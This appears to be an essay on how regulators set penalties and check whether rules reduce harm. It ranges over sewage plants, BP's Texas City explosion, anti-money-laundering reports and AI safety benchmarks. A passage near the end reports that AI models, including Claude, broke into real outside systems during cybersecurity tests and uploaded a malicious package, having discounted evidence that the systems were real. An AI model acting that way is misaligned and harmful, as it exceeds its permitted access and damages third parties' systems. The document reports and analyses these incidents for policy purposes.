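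Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, studied penalties at the state's sewage-treatment plants between 2000 and 2014. Similar violations often drew different penalties. To find out why, they built a model in which the regulator sets each plant's penalties and the plant decides how much to spend on avoiding violations. Enforcement became stricter in the mid-2000s, after the state introduced a new computer system and an office to help the boards. The researchers used the plants' response to that change to estimate each plant's compliance costs.

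Most of the variation in penalties came from differences in those costs. If every plant had faced a regulator with the same typical priorities, the spread of penalties would have narrowed by only about 11 percent, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The researchers then simulated a single schedule of penalties for all plants. Violations fell by about 6 percent on average, and total penalties rose by about 1 percent. But violations tended to increase at major plants and at those posing a high threat to water quality, because the uniform penalties were more lenient for them than those the boards had imposed.

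The average can mislead. Suppose small plants commit 1,000 violations a year, each doing one unit of harm, and major plants commit 200, each doing five units. A uniform schedule cuts violations at small plants to 900 but raises them at major plants to 230. Total violations fall by 6 percent, from 1,200 to 1,130, but harm rises from 2,000 units to 2,050.

Another simulation let penalties differ between plants but charged each plant the same amount for every violation. The boards had actually charged more per violation when a plant had many. With flat charges, they would have had to impose about 10 percent more in penalties to get the same compliance. Escalating charges put the most pressure on the plants that commit the most violations and avoid heavy penalties for an occasional lapse.

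These results favour discretion, but they don't show that officials used it well. Kang and Silveira also simulated a very strict regulator, who cared as much about pollution at every plant as the most concerned board did about any plant and found penalties easy to impose. In that simulation, violations fell by 51 percent. They treat this as an upper limit on the share of violations that might be due to corruption or lack of effort, and warn that it rests on extreme assumptions. The true share could be anywhere between zero and about half, which leaves open how much capture, the tendency of regulators to serve the firms they regulate, contributes to violations.

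The boards acted as though a violation did 47 percent more harm in a county with high household incomes than in a poorer one. Kang and Silveira see this as a sign that regulators reflect what local people want, since richer communities may value clean water more. A resident of a poorer county might reasonably think it unfair to get less protection.

### A mandatory penalty that often went uncollected

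California had already tried to limit its regulators' discretion. Since 2000 it has required a penalty of at least $3,000 for each serious violation of a pollution limit, and for less serious violations if a plant repeats them often enough. In 2004 it extended the minimum penalty to late reports.

In practice, the boards often imposed no penalty. *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?* (Treves, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2007 they had a backlog of more than 12,000 violations at over 450 facilities. The share of violations in the backlog ranged from 18 percent in one region to more than 90 percent in another. The law set the penalty but no deadline for imposing it, so the boards still decided, in effect, which violators paid.

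Delays in enforcement also did damage. One board penalised a development project six years after it had stopped discharging, when the sampling data no longer existed. A wastewater manager complained that receiving about six years of violations at once made the city look irresponsible. Plant operators who don't know they are breaking the rules, or think nobody minds, have little reason to change.

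In 2008 the state cleared nearly all of the backlog by offering quick settlements. The minimum penalty stayed the same while the chance of paying it jumped, so the researchers could test whether making a penalty more certain improves behaviour. They compared California's public sewage plants with a weighted mix of plants in 33 other states that had followed a similar trend before 2008.

The researchers found no effect on ammonia, suspended and dissolved solids, or organic waste. Bacteria and similar contaminants may have fallen, but the evidence was too weak to be sure. The clearest change was a sharp drop in late reports from private dischargers, although the researchers had no other states to compare this result with. Public plants, which had filed few late reports to begin with, showed no such drop.

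The size of the penalty explains much of this. Filing a report on time costs almost nothing, so a $3,000 penalty is a strong incentive to do it, but it is a weak incentive to rebuild a treatment plant. Pismo Beach spent $14 million on its plant, or $700,000 a year if it lasts 20 years and interest is ignored. At $3,000 each, the city would have to avoid about 233 violations a year for the saved penalties to cover the cost. One operator told the researchers that "you can't do anything in wastewater for $3,000", and another city simply budgeted about $30,000 a year for fines.

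Pismo Beach did rebuild, after about $375,000 in penalties and a lot of critical local news coverage. Embarrassment may have mattered more than the money. Paso Robles accumulated nearly $1 million in penalties while its violations rose from about 10 a year to more than 100. Much of its problem was salt from water softeners in homes and businesses, which the plant didn't control, and residents resisted paying for a softer water supply. The city solved the problem with a $49 million upgrade.

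These findings also weaken Kang and Silveira's model, which attributes the fall in Californian violations after the mid-2000s to stricter enforcement. Treves and colleagues studied a slightly later change and a different measure of pollution, but most of the apparent effect of enforcement disappeared when they compared California with other states. If plants respond less to penalties than the model assumes, the simulated changes in violations are probably too large. The warning about uniform penalties could still hold, since it depends mainly on which plants the boards had been treating more strictly.

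California also lets small, poor communities spend their penalties on repairs. At seven plants that did so, pollution readings fell relative to the legal limit by about 26 percentage points more than expected over two years. Seven plants are too few for a firm conclusion, and the result was weaker under other methods. The option makes sense for a town short of money, because a fine would use up some of what it needs for repairs. But it also gave regulators back some discretion. One board let a seafood-processing plant spend up to $161,000 in penalties this way because a public harbour district owned it, which technically made it a "small community".

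### Raising the pressure in steps

A regulator can make its decisions more predictable without giving up its discretion. *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes that regulators arrange their responses as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the broad base because it should be enough for most firms. The levels above it are a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally loss of the licence. The regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm doesn't fix the problem, and moves back down when it does.

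The harsher steps make the gentler ones work, because a manager who knows that ignoring friendly advice will lead to a penalty, and later to closure, has a reason to take the advice. Starting gently also saves money and preserves goodwill, because a firm that made an honest mistake has no need to hire lawyers. And the regulator doesn't have to guess at the outset whether a firm is careless or confused, because the firm's response will show it.

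Escalation works only if the regulator can tell whether the firm has fixed the fault, and a missing saw guard is easier to check than a bank's culture. It suits violations that recur, but not those whose first consequence could be a disaster. An inspector who finds a reactor lid corroded down to its lining should shut the plant, even if its managers have been cooperative.

The most severe steps also have to be believable. A town cannot do without its sewage plant, so a California board can't credibly threaten to close one. The same is true of a country's only large aircraft manufacturer. Here the regulator needs strong measures short of closure, such as limiting production, as the FAA did with Boeing, or replacing the managers.

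The banking regulators' three steps already form a small pyramid. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners kept adding findings at the middle step instead of moving up. Sixteen months passed between the serious criticisms of November 2021 and the bank's failure. With five steps and a four-month wait before each move up, regulators would have reached the top only in the month the bank collapsed. An agency therefore needs deadlines for moving up, and shorter ones when the danger is growing. California's experience suggests that deadlines can help. In 2010 the state required its boards to act within 18 months on violations subject to the minimum penalty, and the boards dealt with 80 percent of those from 2016 within two years.

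### Giving reasons

Having to explain a decision in writing makes it harder for officials to decide on a whim or as a favour, and lets others compare the explanation with those in similar cases. The NRC requires its staff to document the reasons for a finding's colour, and publishes them as far as security permits. A plant can submit its own evidence and, in some circumstances, appeal. Managers who depart from the normal method for rating a fault must justify doing so, and nobody can use the departure as a precedent.

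Bank examiners now have a similar duty. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), they must give a bank the basis for a formal warning or a finding that a practice is unsafe, using "objective facts and sound reasoning". This should make careless criticism rarer, and it gives the bank something specific to dispute on appeal.

However, the duty applies mostly to decisions to act. An examiner has to justify a warning to a bank that may appeal, but doesn't have to justify the lack of one to anybody outside the agency. The Federal Reserve's revised principles add to the imbalance by encouraging banks to tell senior officials when examiners don't follow the principles. Depositors would suffer from a missing warning, but they can't appeal because examination findings are confidential. An examiner who wants to avoid disputes will therefore issue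 fewer warnings, whether or not the banks are safe.

An agency could correct this by requiring its staff to write a short explanation whenever a serious finding is still open after a set time and they have not escalated it. For Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors would have had to explain every few months why so many unresolved findings did not yet justify stronger action. An independent reviewer could read a random sample of these explanations, and the agency could publish them after a few years, when they would no longer start a bank run.

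Explanations take time, and a long one can become another document that nobody reads. The NRC limits this problem by telling staff to stop refining an estimate when further work is unlikely to change their response. It also accepts that they may have to act on reasonable judgement without proof. For most decisions, a page would be enough to state the fault, the harm it could cause, the strongest argument against the chosen response, and the date the agency will review the decision.

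## Checking whether the rules reduce harm

An agency can inspect the right firms and punish real faults for years without learning whether fewer people get hurt. Its annual report usually lists inspections, forms received and violations closed, which describe the agency's own work. To learn whether harm has fallen, the agency has to test the markers it relies on and look for evidence that accidents, or the events that lead to them, have become rarer.

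### Testing a marker

A useful marker predicts harm, still predicts it after firms learn that the regulator uses it, and leads to less harm when firms improve it. Many markers meet only some of these conditions. The risk score for English hospitals never predicted inspectors' ratings, and German banks' default estimates became unreliable once those estimates determined capital requirements. The banks' case is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

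The last requirement is the easiest to overlook. Suppose refineries with a full-time safety manager have two serious leaks a year and the others have four. Making every refinery hire one might not reduce leaks, because owners who hire a safety manager voluntarily probably also replace old pipes. If the rule makes careless owners hire a manager and they change nothing else, their refineries will still have four leaks a year. A regulator could test the rule by first imposing it on refineries picked at random and comparing their leaks with those at the other refineries for a couple of years before extending it.

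### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly after 1 p.m. the liquid had reached 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a 1950s vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers close to the stack, and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

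The refinery had been improving by the measure BP watched most closely, its injury rate. In July 2004 its managers told the visiting head of BP's refining business that the rate was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might also be the best ever.

BP had other figures that suggested the opposite. Leaks and other releases from pipes and vessels rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, though better reporting might explain some of the increase. The refinery's completion rate for process safety repairs and other actions fell from 95 to 79 percent. Its process safety manager said the decline followed a 2003 decision to drop that figure from the bonus formula. An industry comparison ranked the refinery 79th of 82 in the country for how much of the time its equipment was fit to run. In its 2005 business plan,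 the refinery warned that it would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months.

Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents, because these are the most common. Handrails and gloves prevent them but do nothing about a faulty level gauge. BP's injury rate may have been a good guide to everyday injuries, but it was almost no help in judging the chance of an explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. OSHA also used injury rates to choose sites. *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that OSHA had made only one planned process safety inspection of the refinery, in 1998.

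BP then set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, was a member. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling process hazards well at its five American refineries. It proposed an index that would count every fire, explosion and hazardous release, along with injuries and deaths from process accidents, and adjust the total for the refinery's size and its workers' exposure. These counts are lagging indicators, which record failures that have already happened. The panel also recommended that BP track leading indicators, such as overdue equipment inspections, which can reveal a neglected safeguard before it fails.

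The panel told BP to have a reasonable set of indicators working within six months, because a long search for perfect ones would probably do more harm than good. BP was to re-examine each indicator at least every two years and replace the index once the industry agreed on something better. The American Petroleum Institute published a common set of indicators in 2010. The Chemical Safety Board lists tracking such indicators among the advances since 2005, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*.

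The panel's advice to tie a significant part of managers' pay to process safety indicators seems riskier. The fall in completed actions after 2003 suggests that bonuses influence what managers attend to. But a manager who earns more when there are fewer leaks also has a reason not to record a small one, and the panel thought that BP's refineries were probably underreporting near misses. It would be safer to pay managers for completed equipment inspections, with somebody independent checking a sample, than for a low count of incidents.

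### Why rare disasters defeat a simple comparison

The obvious way to evaluate a rule is to count accidents before and after it. Imagine 500 plants that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a major accident in a year. Together they would average 0.5 accidents a year, or one every two years. If a new rule halves that risk, the average falls to 0.25, or one every four years.

The regulator would expect five accidents in the decade before the rule and two or three in the decade after it. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. Even if the rule works, there is a 23 percent probability that the second decade has at least as many accidents as the first. If the rule did nothing, there would still be a 44 percent probability of fewer accidents in the second decade.

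For a reliable answer, a standard approximation gives the number of years needed on each side:

years ≈ 7.84 × (*a* + *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

*a* and *b* are the numbers of accidents per year before and after the rule. The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices, a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.25, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.75 ÷ 0.0625, or 94. The regulator would need roughly 90 years of records before the rule and another 90 after it, and by then few of the original plants would still exist.

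The timing of safety rules also makes before-and-after comparisons less reliable. Governments tend to write rules just after a disaster, often after an unlucky run of them. Accidents would probably have become less frequent in the following years anyway, so even a useless rule will tend to look effective.

Applying the rule to a random half of the plants would solve the timing problem but not the shortage of accidents. Each group would have only 250 plants, so the comparison would take about 188 years. Ten countries of the same size could pool their results and finish a before-and-after comparison in about nine years if they adopted the same rule and recorded accidents the same way.

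### What a regulator can count instead

Near misses are much more common than disasters. If there are 100 near misses for every accident and the rule halves both, a before-and-after comparison needs only about a year on each side. But near misses are counted only if someone reports them. Suppose there are 50 near misses a year and workers report 40 percent of them, or 20. If the rule cuts the true number to 25 and its new hotline raises the reporting rate to 80 percent, the count is still 20, even though near misses have halved. Fear lowers the reporting rate. According to Texas City's 2005 plan, the site was not reporting every incident because people feared the consequences, so a falling count there might only have meant that people had become more afraid to report.

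Precursor events are failures that take a plant part of the way to an accident. A nuclear regulator can weight them using the same kind of estimate it uses to rate faults, so that the loss of a backup generator counts far more than a blown fuse. This is better than treating all near misses alike, but it would still miss warning signs like the rust at Davis-Besse.

A regulator can also test a safeguard by staging the event it is meant to prevent. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Counting real attacks could not have exposed that weakness, because there were hardly any. Staged tests show only whether a safeguard works against the attacks that testers think of, on the day they try them, and not how often people attempt real attacks. Staff who recognise the testers may also behave differently.

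Finally, a regulator can vary its inspections at random, as in the Gujarat and OSHA studies. This is the best way to find out whether inspections reduce harm, but it only works for harms common enough to measure, such as pollution or ordinary injuries. An agency that assumed inspections had the same effect on explosions would be repeating BP's mistake.

Because these substitutes have different weaknesses, it helps to use several at once. Underreporting could explain a fall in reported leaks, but it is unlikely to be the only cause if overdue repairs also fall and staged tests find fewer failures.

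### Twenty-six million reports

Money laundering has the same problem for a different reason. It is common, but most of it goes undetected. American banks have to send the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) a suspicious activity report when they notice a possibly criminal transaction of $5,000 or more, and a currency report for cash transactions above $10,000. FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and 21.5 million currency reports, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). These counts of filings don't show whether money laundering has decreased.

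The first number can grow while the reports become less useful. Takáts (2006) showed this with a simple model in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. In the model, a bank sees an imperfect warning sign about each transfer and decides whether to report the transfer. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transfer that the government later proves was laundering, but it pays nothing for reporting an honest customer.

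Suppose 100 of 10,000 transfers are laundering, and the warning sign is right 90 percent of the time for both laundering and honest transfers. It flags 90 laundering transfers and 990 honest ones. If the bank reports only the flagged transfers, investigators get 1,080 reports, of which 8.3 percent concern laundering. Of the 8,920 transfers the bank doesn't report, only 10, or 0.11 percent, are laundering.

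The bank will report a transfer if doing so costs less than the fine it risks:

cost of a report < chance of laundering × chance the government proves it × fine

Suppose a report costs $100 and the government would prove 20 percent of unreported cases. The bank saves money by reporting flagged transfers once the fine exceeds $6,000, and by reporting unflagged ones as well once it exceeds about $446,000. Investigators then receive 10,000 reports, of which 1 percent concern laundering, the same share they would find by picking transfers at random.

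Takáts argued for lower fines for missed reports and a fee for each report filed, to discourage banks from filing needless ones. He also concluded, counterintuitively, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate more harmful laundering harder, making missed reports more likely to be discovered, so an unchanged fine would push banks to report everything.

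The model reduces each report to a yes or no, omitting that real reports describe what happened and that investigators can search them by name years later. An extra report therefore does less damage than it would if a detective had to read every one. Takáts pointed out that American prosecutions fell while fines and reports rose, but prosecutions fall for many reasons. Evidence from Italy also points the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks can evidently produce useful reports, at least up to a point.

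FinCEN has extensive evidence that people use the reports, but most of it doesn't show whether the reports reduce harm. Officials searched the data 63.9 million times in 2025. The reports had some connection to 38.8 percent of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime, but someone who moves a lot of money will often appear in a report anyway, so a connection doesn't mean that the FBI needed the report. About 1,400 people who search the data answered a survey, and 91 percent of them called it valuable, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit how useful the results are.

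The share of investigations that start from a report is more telling than the share in which investigators search the data. The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service searched the data in 94 percent of their cases, but only 11.7 percent of their new investigations started from a filing. Nearly all of those started from suspicious activity reports. About 1 percent of investigations started from currency reports, though these are more than four times as numerous. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says the 11.7 percent continues a four-year decline and takes this as a sign that the reports are losing value. That is possible, but the share would also fall if investigators received more tips from elsewhere.

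In *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified a more basic gap. Law enforcement agencies usually don't record whether a report was useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped. An agency could fill much of this gap cheaply by tracking a random sample of reports. If it tracked 2,000 for five years and 60 of them contributed to a charge or a seizure, it could say with reasonable confidence that between 2.3 and 3.8 percent of all reports contribute to one. Banks could then compare the useful reports with the rest.

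The currency threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1972. GAO calculated that if it had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer currency reports in every year since 2014. GAO also found that investigators had looked at only a small percentage of the reports. These findings make a strong case for raising the threshold, but not a complete one, because even reports that nobody reads may deter some people from bringing large amounts of cash to a bank.

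In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' programmes by their effectiveness rather than by "check-the-box" compliance. Once a bank had properly set up a programme, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, and in late October Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the changes as proposals. On Takáts's reasoning, the changes should reduce defensive reporting, since a bank would have less to fear from an isolated miss. But FinCEN still imposes large fines, including one of $125 million on UBS Financial Services in August for wilful violations. As the consultancy K2 Integrity points out, the proposal also would not change the reporting requirements or reveal how investigators use the reports. It is hard to see how an examiner will judge effectiveness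 without that information.

### Whether AI safety scores track safety

AI developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and many benchmarks are said to measure safety. Ren and colleagues examined such claims in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of dozens of models a single score for general capability, based on its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked how closely the models' scores on each safety benchmark followed their capability scores.

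Scores on many safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A developer could therefore report progress on "safety" just by training a more capable model. However, resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, had little to do with capability, and more capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

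A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models tell users fewer falsehoods, users are better off, whatever the reason. But a regulator who accepted such a score as evidence of safety work would be rewarding something developers were going to do anyway. The models that Ren and colleagues tested are long out of date, so the correlations they found may have changed.

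In a later study, *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, so a reader often can't tell whether a two-point lead is real or due to chance. The gap Hsu and Arnesen found between safety tests and real use is a further problem, because a score can misstate the level of danger even when the test measures the right kind of behaviour.

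None of this shows whether a model with a better score causes less harm. To find out, someone would have to compare scores before release with rates of harmful behaviour afterwards, across many models and developers.

### What incident reports collect

Reports of things that have gone wrong are another way to check. California's SB 53 makes developers report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's definition covers four kinds of event:

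- tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or stealing them, in a way that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law reserves for dangers of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

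The first three count only if somebody has been hurt or the harm is enormous. This is like counting refinery explosions and ignoring leaks. The European Union's code of practice also covers less severe incidents. Its signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15.

The events of summer 2026 show why the difference matters. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that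 the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

Earlier checks had not revealed either failure. A hacking test gives a successful break-in the same score whether the target is a simulation or a real business. The score also rests on the assumption that the test is sealed off, which was false here. A conventional safety test would not easily have shown how the models behave when they are told that a situation is fake but the evidence suggests it is real. A tester would have to build something convincingly real and then describe it as a simulation, which is roughly what these companies did by accident.

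The disclosures can't show how common the behaviour is. Four incidents in 1,000 test runs would be alarming, while four in 10 million would suggest that the models nearly always stop, or that the misconfiguration was very rare. A regulator would need the number of runs in which a model had internet access and some reason to notice it. It would also need to know how thoroughly each company had searched its old logs, since a developer that searched carefully would look worse than one that didn't.

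On a plain reading, SB 53 would not have required reports of incidents like these if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed far below $1 billion and no model deceived its developer. The European code's clause on cybersecurity breaches fits them better. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar scheme for AI could cover any case in which a model acted outside its permitted systems, even if it did no damage. Without some protection from penalties, companies might search their logs less thoroughly.

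### Retiring a rule

A marker that once worked can stop working, so every rule needs some way to end. The simplest is a review date. American law already requires agencies to review rules within ten years if they significantly affect many small businesses, but an inconclusive review usually leaves the rule in place. Under a sunset clause, the rule lapses unless somebody renews it. This forces a decision, though a busy legislature may renew every rule in one vote or let a good one lapse by accident.

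A trial suspension can produce evidence that a review can't. FinCEN recently lifted two requirements before moving to abolish them. It stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners in March 2025 and made that permanent in August 2026. It also exempted banks from rechecking a corporate customer's owners each time the customer opened a new account, and in November it proposed writing the exemption into its rules, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The announcement mentioned burden and flexibility but included no results from the period without the checks.

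That looks like a wasted opportunity, because FinCEN could have exempted a random half of banks for two years and then compared how often each group's shell-company customers turned up in investigations. It already varies another requirement by place. Until March 2027, money transmitters in certain postcodes near the Mexican border must report cash transactions from $1,000 upwards instead of $10,000. Comparing them with similar businesses just outside those areas might show whether the extra reports lead to anything.

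Suspending a rule to test it is a poor idea where the first sign of a mistake could be an explosion. Whether a rule against rare disasters is kept depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must show that the rule works, nearly all such rules will be repealed, because nobody can wait 90 years for the data. The same lack of data means that none will ever be repealed if firms must show that the rule doesn't work.

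A fairer approach is to calculate how likely the rule must be to work to justify its cost. In the example of the 500 plants, the rule might either halve accidents or do nothing. If it works, it prevents one accident every four years. If that accident would have been as costly as Texas City, where losses exceeded $1.5 billion, preventing it is worth $375 million a year, before putting any value on the lives. If the rule costs each plant $20,000 a year, or $10 million in total, it is worth keeping even with a 3 percent chance of working. If it costs each plant $500,000 a year, the chance must be at least 67 percent, and the regulator should be able to explain, step by step, how the rule prevents an accident and what the substitute measures show.

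Firms that want such a rule removed should have to name the hazard it was written for and say what now controls that hazard. They can only do that if someone recorded the hazard when the rule was written. An agency could attach a short note to each new rule stating the harm it addresses, the marker it uses, the date of the next review and the evidence that would justify dropping it. The Baker panel did much of this for its own incident index in a few sentences.
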